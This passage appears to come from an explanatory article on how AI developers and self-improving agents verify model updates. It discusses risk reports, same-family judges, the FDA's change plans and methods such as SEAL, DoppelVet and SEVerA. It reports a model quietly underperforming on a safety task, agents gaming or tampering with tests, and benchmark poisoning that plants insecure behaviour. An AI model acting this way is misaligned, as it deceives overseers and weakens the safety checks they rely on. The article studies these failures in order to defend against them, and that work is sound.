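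Another disclosure shows how a model can affect safety research without any hidden plan. For a controlled experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misaligned. Claude improved existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and did not make this clear. Staff discovered this three days later, when someone read the notebook by hand. thezvi thinks that Claude's reluctance was reasonable and that the problem was its failure to disclose it. If a model quietly held back while designing a test for its successor, the test would be weaker than its users believed.

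### Claude reviews the assessment

The August report includes Claude's review of the assessment. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the reviewer as an instance of Mythos 5 with access to internal messages, documents and code. The reviewer criticized parts of the argument. According to thezvi, it doubted Anthropic's claim that knowing what it would measure had not distorted the results, and cited the training-data mistake as a reason.

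A review like this can be useful even to someone who doesn't trust the reviewer. Anthropic's staff can check the objection against the incident Claude cited, just as anyone can run a network on a proposed counterexample. Claude's approval of the rest of the report is much less useful, because readers have no comparable way to check it. The review therefore works better as an addition to human review than as a substitute for it.

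### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the arguments in two versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers the 11 February version, for which METR had access to the unredacted text. In its review of a version it received on 3 March, METR judged that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but could have used more analysis in places.

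METR was more critical of another part of Anthropic's case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), also from February, covers the whole company. It repeats the sabotage argument and rates the risk from automated research and development as "very low". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* finds that this section does not adequately support its conclusion. It criticizes the section for omitting the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before fully automating it, and for relying on a staff survey.

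Anthropic used the survey because Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the test thresholds below which the company could have ruled out the danger. On one task, the model made code run 427 times as fast, when a 300-fold improvement was supposed to represent 40 hours of expert work. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given better supporting tools. None thought it could, but their estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%.

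METR doubts such surveys because its own research has shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when they had taken 19% longer. The survey was the only piece of evidence produced without an AI model, but its answers could still be inaccurate.

An outside reader can find gaps in an argument, as METR did, but someone has to inspect the code or rerun the tests on separate infrastructure to detect altered test software.

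### Judges from the same model family

Critics worry that a judge from the same family as the tested model will share its weaknesses. The judge might favor related models, or it might be impartial and still miss a problem because it makes the same mistake.

Researchers have found some signs that language models favor their own answers. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and co-workers had language models judge answers from several chatbots, and compared the verdicts with those of human judges. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. Zheng and his colleagues had too little data to establish that the models were biased.

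In a 2026 test, Anthropic told each model that it was grading its own work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed modest self-preference when the quality of an answer was a matter of opinion, while Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 showed effectively none. Anthropic also set up situations in which a misaligned monitor might overlook bad behavior by another copy of itself. It found nothing worrying, although the samples were small and Opus 4.5 did most of the grading.

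These results are evidence against favoritism but provide little evidence about shared blind spots. In 2025 Elliot Kim and co-workers compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes even when they came from different companies.

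Using another company's model as the judge can therefore help, but it doesn't make the judge independent. A developer could measure the remaining problem by having people find flaws in the tested model, rather than planting artificial ones, and checking how many of the real flaws each judge misses.

### OpenAI and Google

When OpenAI announced GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, it called the model its first to be instrumental in creating itself. The development team had used early versions to debug the model's training and diagnose its test results. OpenAI presented this as an achievement, while Anthropic disclosed a similar use of Opus 4.6 as a risk to the evaluation.

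Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* compares several companies' safety documents on a related question, whether misalignment could spread between copies of a model already in use. According to the paper, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 has substantially more relevant evidence than xAI's for Grok 4.1, for example about monitoring. The paper also rates Meta's report on Muse Spark as better in one respect, because Meta combined its evidence into an overall assessment. When a company publishes test results without such an argument, readers cannot see which conclusions depend on which test or judge.

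The external reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro warned that a model now in use could weaken the safety infrastructure that will later be used to assess its successor.

### Agreeing on the test before the update exists

Since a change in the law in December 2022, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to approve some updates to AI medical devices in advance. It can authorize a device together with a predetermined change control plan, and the manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again for each one.

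Under the FDA's guidance, a manufacturer should describe the planned changes, explain how it will develop, test and install them, and assess their benefits and risks. The testing section includes criteria that each update must meet. For example, a company that sells software for detecting strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could require every new version to detect at least 95% of the strokes in a set of scans reserved for testing, without raising more false alarms than the current version. If an update fails, the company can't install it under the plan. If the company wants to use the software for a different disease, it generally has to go back to the FDA.

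People choose the specification and the acceptance rule before the update exists, so the update can't influence either one. This removes an important part of the circularity. The regulator also sees both in advance, so a company under time pressure can't quietly lower the standard when a new version falls short.

The plan doesn't guarantee that the verifier is sound. The reserved scans may not represent future patients, or the test software may have a bug. Repeated attempts also weaken a fixed test. If a company tries 20 inadequate versions and each has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If an AI model maintains the test software after the plan is approved, the problem that Anthropic disclosed recurs.

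The approach suits stroke detection because the software has one job and doctors can establish the right answer for each scan. A general model has no fixed list of uses, and its successor may have abilities that nobody thought to test. Tests also quickly become too easy. Opus 4.6 scored close to 100% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, and Anthropic reported that its current cybersecurity tests could no longer track progress. Software that reads scans also cannot recognize a test, whereas Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned about whether it was being tested.

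Anthropic's February sabotage report contains the beginnings of a change plan. A patch to an already assessed model needs no new audit if the patch uses less than 5% of the original fine-tuning compute and there is good reason to expect no substantial change in the relevant behavior. A new model fine-tuned from the same base in a similar way might need only a lighter audit. If a model goes through at least five times as many reinforcement-learning episodes as its predecessor, Anthropic accepts that the earlier argument may no longer apply.

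But Anthropic sets these limits itself and can change them. When Opus 4.6 reached the thresholds for automated research, the company turned to its staff survey, and by August it had reworded some of its risk thresholds. A manufacturer whose update missed a criterion in its FDA plan would have to ask the agency before changing that criterion.

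## Self-improving agents that can change their own tests

Anthropic can move its own thresholds, but people at the company still decide whether to release each model. A self-improving agent leaves most such decisions to software. It works in a loop:

1. The current version of the agent proposes a change to its own code, its stored memory or its weights.
2. An acceptance rule, the procedure that decides whether to install an update, tests the changed version.
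3. If the rule accepts the change, the changed version becomes the current one and makes the next proposal. Otherwise the old version stays and tries again.

A wrongly accepted change therefore affects both the agent's work and its later proposals. How much an acceptance is worth depends on who controls the rule:

- People may write the rule before the loop starts, so that no version of the agent can alter it.
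- The agent may write some of the tests that the rule uses.
- The agent may be able to edit the rule itself.

These cases can be hard to tell apart in practice. When Claude Opus 4.6 debugged the software that was testing it, Anthropic had set the rule, but the model could have affected how the rule worked.

### Test scores in place of proofs

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would change itself only after proving the change useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) consider such proofs impossible in practice for most changes, and their *Darwin Gödel Machine* uses test scores instead. It is an early working example of a self-improving agent. The system started from a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose weights stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, a program picked an agent from an archive. That agent read the records of its own test runs, chose a feature to add, and rewrote its own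 code. The new version was then tested on a coding benchmark and joined the archive if it still ran and could still edit code. The program favored high-scoring agents but kept the others, since a mediocre version sometimes led to a good one later.

The best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The system also did better than a version in which the original agent made all the changes, which suggests that the agents were getting better at improving agents.

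The agents could not edit the program that ran the archive, so they could not change the rule. But Pu and colleagues report that in one experiment, a version still did well by defeating a check instead of satisfying it.

A fixed rule can also be unsound. The Darwin Gödel Machine used SWE-bench Verified, the 500 problems left after 93 programmers screened 1,699. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a paper about software that writes verifiers, reports that a year later 26 of the 500 still had tests that accepted wrong solutions. It also cites an exploit that scored 100% without solving any problems. The official tests ran in a container that the submitted code could modify, so the rule was not fixed in practice.

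### When the agent writes the tests

Many tasks come without tests, and people can't write new ones after every change, so developers often let the agent write them. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, measured how well this works. They had seven language models write programs to play five Atari games. Each run lasted ten rounds, and in each round the model saw its current program, its own tests and their results, then rewrote both the program and the tests. To measure the final program's real quality, they ran it in 30 hidden games under changed conditions, such as the game sometimes repeating the player's last action.

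All 35 combinations of model and game scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the model's own tests, and GPT-5.5 got a perfect score every time. In the hidden games, 15 of the 35 did worse than random play.

| Game | GPT-5.5's own score | Hidden score | Random play | Human player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.00 | 7.4 | 1.7 | 30.5 |
| Pong | 1.00 | −21.0 | −20.7 | 14.6 |
| Space Invaders | 1.00 | 271.8 | 148.0 | 1,668.7 |
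| Seaquest | 1.00 | 0.0 | 68.4 | 42,054.7 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 1.00 | 879.0 | 307.3 | 6,951.6 |

A score of −21 in Pong means losing every point.

Some programs never learned to play, and their tests were too easy to reveal it. Others found a good strategy and later overwrote it, while the tests changed to suit the new program. In one run on Breakout, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's program passed nearly all of its own tests throughout, while its real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and ended at 12.2.

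Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to destroy good strategies, while stronger ones are more stable but test under the wrong conditions. Their data support the claim about test conditions better than the claim about stability. In a Breakout comparison that gave every method the same number of proposals, GPT-5.5 lost more than half of its best score by the end, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost about a third.

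Stricter rules for the agent's own tests didn't help much. Guo and colleagues tried allowing only changes that made the tests harder, but a harder test can still measure the wrong thing. They separately tried requiring each program to beat a trivial program. On Breakout, both rules gave worse results than no rule for four of six models.

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more careful self-testing may fail. Let α be the chance that a rule rejects a good update and β the chance that it accepts a bad one. If the rule uses only evidence that the agent can see, then

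α + β ≥ 1 − *d*,

where *d* measures how differently good and bad updates show up in that evidence, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (always distinguishable). If *d* is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 0.8, so at least one of them is 40% or more. The only way out is evidence that separates good updates from bad ones more clearly.

Their remedy, SEAL, uses a program outside the agent's control to play hidden games with both the current version and the proposed one. The program rejects the proposal if it does clearly worse, and the agent learns only whether its proposal passed. On Breakout, all six models finished with higher scores than they had without protection, and Gemini-3-Flash went from 7.9 to 30.0, about the same as the human player's score. Telling the agent its hidden scores after a rejection made the results worse for five of the six models.

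These averages come from only three runs each, and some of the results vary greatly between runs. It is also unclear how much of the gain came from hiding the test. When each method had the same number of proposals, the average final score was 7.7 with no protection, 13.9 with a rule that used the agent's own tests and restored the old version after a failure, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain in that comparison therefore came from being able to restore the old version.

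The hidden test was also unreliable. In one long run, it accepted a version whose hidden-test score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2, although its real score had dropped from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later proposals, so the agent kept the worse program.

### Updates that a verifier can't tell apart

A hidden test still can't detect behavior it doesn't measure. *DoppelVet* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a small simulated world where an agent has to reach a goal without disturbing the sushi on a conveyor belt. Four possible programs reach the goal in five steps and earn a task score of 50, but two of them knock the sushi out of place. An acceptance rule based only on the score and the number of steps must accept or reject all four together, whatever its threshold.

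DoppelVet adds a comparison before the agent keeps an update.

1. It searches for an alternative update that gives the original verifier exactly the same readings but behaves as differently as possible.
2. It runs both updates from the same starting state.
3. An AI judge sees the two records side by side and rates how risky the proposed update is compared with the alternative. The judge does this twice, with the records in a different order, and DoppelVet averages the ratings.
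4. DoppelVet accepts the update, rejects it or abstains. If it found no suitable alternative, it abstains and the agent stays as it was.

The comparison helps because a judge who sees only the route through the sushi may assume there is no other way to the goal and that the harm is unavoidable.

Duan and colleagues followed 464 starting programs through ten generations of updates. Under the original rule, 30.39% of them became less safe than at the start, at least temporarily. With DoppelVet this fell to 0.43%, or two programs, and both had recovered by the end. The share of runs that accepted any harmful update fell from 47.41% to 0.86%. DoppelVet still kept about 90% of the safe updates it had the chance to accept. A rival method, in which four AI critics examined each update without an alternative to compare it with, left 6.68% of programs less safe at some point.

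These worlds are so small that a computer can run every possible program. Results were weaker for customer-service agents, whose updates were notes stored in memory. Rule violations fell only from 40 to 34 in 176 conversations. In the 24 cases where two notes led to different outcomes, DoppelVet picked the safer note 16 times. Choosing by coin toss would do at least that well about one time in 13.

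The strongest judges also had little to gain from comparing updates in the simulated worlds. Claude Opus 5 could already separate harmful from safe updates almost perfectly when it saw the full record of a single run. For such a judge, seeing the whole run matters more than seeing an alternative update. If both updates are harmful, the comparison can at best identify the less harmful one.

### Proofs that hold for any weights

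*SEVerA* (Banerjee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proves properties of an agent that don't depend on its weights, so each change to the weights doesn't have to be judged. An AI model writes the agent as a program in Dafny, a language in which specifications are written alongside the code. Each time the program calls a language model, a contract defines what counts as a valid answer. If an answer breaks the contract, the program asks again, and after repeated failures it uses a simple fallback that Dafny has proved to meet the contract.

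Every call therefore returns a valid answer, however bad the model is. Dafny proves that the whole program meets the user's specification as long as each call satisfies its contract. Since the proof does not depend on the weights, the developer can retrain the model without a new proof.

One test task was to add notes to a program to help a verifier prove it correct. AI agents have cheated at this by quietly changing the program to make it easier to verify. Here the contract requires the program to stay the same apart from the notes. A fallback could return the program untouched, which would follow this rule but not help the verifier.

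SEVerA broke no constraints on any of its four kinds of task. On the program-verification task, 97.0% of its results passed, compared with 86.9% for the best competing method. Banerjee and colleagues think the constraints helped by ruling out bad candidates early. The guarantee covers only what the user wrote down. For example, a contract can require an airline's agent to confirm a customer's identity before changing a booking, but not to give good advice. The guarantee also relies on checkers that the user supplied and nobody proved correct.

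The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) ranks verifiers from proof checkers at the top, through AI judges, to a model's own confidence at the bottom. *SEVerA* fits the pattern the survey describes, in which the most convincing self-improvement has come from systems with verifiers near the top, while verifiers near the bottom cover more tasks. The kernel bugs of 2026 show that even a loop with a formal verifier can accept a false improvement, contrary to the survey's claim that such a loop can run indefinitely without doing so.

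### Spending an error budget

When nobody can write a specification, the rule for accepting updates has to rely on test scores, and some useless updates will score well by luck. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) limits this risk over the agent's whole life. The developer chooses an error budget, such as a 5% chance of ever accepting an update that is no improvement, and each proposal may use up part of it.

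The parts can't all be equal, because any fixed allowance would exceed 5% after enough proposals. They have to shrink fast enough for the total to stay within the budget. One way is to halve the allowance each time:

2.5% + 1.25% + 0.625% + … = 5%.

The chance of at least one wrong acceptance is at most the sum of the separate chances, so it stays at or below 5% even if the loop never ends.

A smaller allowance requires more evidence. Suppose the rule gives both versions new tasks and counts only those that exactly one of them solves. If the new version is no better, it wins each such task with a chance of at most one half, and wins *n* in a row with a chance of at most 1/2ⁿ. The table shows how many straight wins an update would need. It also includes a schedule whose allowances shrink more slowly, where proposal number *k* gets 5% divided by *k*(*k* + 1), and these also add up to 5%.

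| Proposal | Allowance, halved each time | Straight wins needed | Allowance, slower schedule | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.5% | 6 | 2.5% | 6 |
| 2nd | 1.25% | 7 | 0.83% | 7 |
| 10th | 0.005% | 15 | 0.045% | 12 |
| 100th | 4 × 10⁻³⁰ % | 105 | 0.0005% | 18 |

A practical test would allow some losses and use more tasks. Later updates need more evidence under either schedule, but a sensible choice of schedule keeps the amount manageable. Rejected proposals also use up their allowances, so many bad proposals make it harder for a later good one to pass. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between wrong acceptances, missed improvements and the amount of testing required. Their demonstration was too short to check the long-run error rate.

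*PACE* (2026) limits the risk of error in each decision, to 5% for example, instead of across all decisions. Its test works like a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on the new version to win each task. The test accepts the update if the gambler's total reaches 20 dollars. If the new version is no better, the chance of this ever happening is at most one in 20, and checking the total after every task does not increase that risk. But in a run of 100 useless proposals, up to five would be accepted on average. The paper also tried a variant that controlled errors across decisions, but it was so strict that it sometimes missed the real improvement entirely.

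These calculations assume that the tests are valid. If an agent repeatedly sees its results on the same tasks, its proposals start to fit those tasks. Pu and colleagues' REUSE method addresses this by telling the agent only whether each proposal passed, and by dividing the error budget among all possible sequences of those answers. Lu points out that a better test score doesn't establish better performance in actual use unless someone separately justifies an allowance for the difference between the two. Asking one AI judge the same question many times doesn't fix this if its errors are correlated. Statistics also can't supply a missing measurement, so a rule based only on the task score would accept the program that knocks over the sushi as readily as the one that doesn't.

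### Changing the verifier

A fixed standard rarely stays adequate, because the agent may pass every test or people may discover a flaw in one. Letting the agent revise the standard freely is dangerous, because scores can then rise when only the standard has changed. Pu and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent's skills and the standards for judging them developed together. When the researchers removed the fixed points of comparison, one standard for written reports eventually let almost everything pass.

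Veritas shows a safer arrangement, in which a fixed rule decides which changes to the verifier are accepted. Veritas guides an AI model in writing a verifier for a given task. In each round, a model or one of the researchers proposed an edit to Veritas. An automatic check rejected edits aimed at particular tasks or benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues kept an edit only if the resulting verifiers agreed more closely with the benchmarks' official verdicts on a separate set of tasks.

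Only four of the 32 edits survived. Two added general advice, such as making each comparison as loose as possible while still distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. The other two mattered only on benchmarks outside the main evaluation. The loop therefore contributed only a small part of Veritas's success. Some of the surviving edits may also have been lucky. If 32 useless edits each had a 5% chance of looking better, one or two would survive on average.

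The official verdicts could also be wrong, so Zhang and colleagues tested the official verifiers before relying on them. For example, they deleted one check from a verifier and looked for a solution that now wrongly passed. If they found none, they had no evidence that their set of solutions tested that check.

Pu and colleagues propose a more general procedure for replacing a verifier. Developers freeze a set of candidate updates, have the old and new verifiers judge them all, and compare the verdicts with a protected reference. The reference is an independent judgment of each candidate that neither the agent nor the new verifier can influence.

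Suppose the verifiers disagree on 60 of 1,000 candidates. The new one accepts 40 that the old one rejected, and by the reference, 35 of these are good and five are bad. It rejects 20 that the old one accepted, of which 15 are bad and five are good. The new verifier therefore wrongly accepts ten fewer bad updates and wrongly rejects 30 fewer good ones. But the five bad updates that only the new verifier accepts should still be examined closely, because an agent that gains from passing the test may learn to produce more like them.

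Each new checker in Milawa came with a proof that it accepted only what the first one could prove, so the upgrades needed no reference. But a new verifier for AI agents usually has to accept some things that the old one rejected, and the old one can't show that they should be accepted.

*Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) reports a partial example. In it, an old and an updated verifier scored the same 360 proposed revisions to written answers. Outside judgments of the 94 revisions the updated verifier selected favored the revision in 73 cases and the original in seven, with 14 ties. This is good evidence that the updated verifier is useful, but showing that it is better than the old one would require the same judgments of the revisions the old one selected.

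Test results also vary when nothing has changed. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) measures this variation by putting a change that does nothing through the same process. A difference between two verifiers means little if it is no larger than this variation.

A more serious weakness of frozen candidates is that no agent produced them to pass the new verifier. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) therefore suggests also running the improvement process under each verifier and comparing the resulting systems on the same outside test. This takes far more resources, but it can reveal whether agents learn to exploit the new verifier. The outside test also prevents the new verifier from being judged by its own standards, under which accepting more updates would look like progress.

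### Who protects the reference

The best available answer is oversight by people outside the self-improvement loop, using storage and machines that the agent can't change. Pu and colleagues recommend that the agent be allowed to propose new safeguards but never to approve one alone. They would also keep final approval, top-level permissions and the power to restore an earlier version out of its reach. They infer these recommendations from cases of tampering and acknowledge that such arrangements still need testing.

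*BOXBOX* (2026), a system for long-running work on speeding up software, applies similar precautions to its verifiers. The verifier has its own copy of the test material, which the agent can't alter. Testers then try to get an invalid solution past the verifier, and repeat each successful attack after fixing the weakness. A person must approve the verifier before publication.

BOXBOX lets the agent see the test material, whereas SEAL performed worse when the agent could see the hidden scores. A reference must always be protected from alteration. It must also be secret if the agent could score well by adapting to the particular tests instead of improving at the task.

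The people in charge also have to protect the reference from outsiders. Pu and colleagues describe an experiment by Roesner and Kohno, who put poisoned tasks into the benchmark of a self-improving coding agent. The tasks led the agent to give itself a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later versions inherited the instruction, wrote insecure code on ordinary tasks, and kept doing so after more rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark. The instruction disappeared in a run on a benchmark that specifically penalized the insecure code. The people in charge therefore need to be able to find and repair every version that learned from the bad tasks, as well as clean the reference.

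The reference, the machine that stores it and the people with access to it all belong to the trusted computing base. These people can make mistakes, and they may use AI models to help write or grade the tests, which would bring back some of the circularity. They need to keep adding new tasks, because the agent can learn something about the hidden test even from an answer of "accepted" or "rejected".
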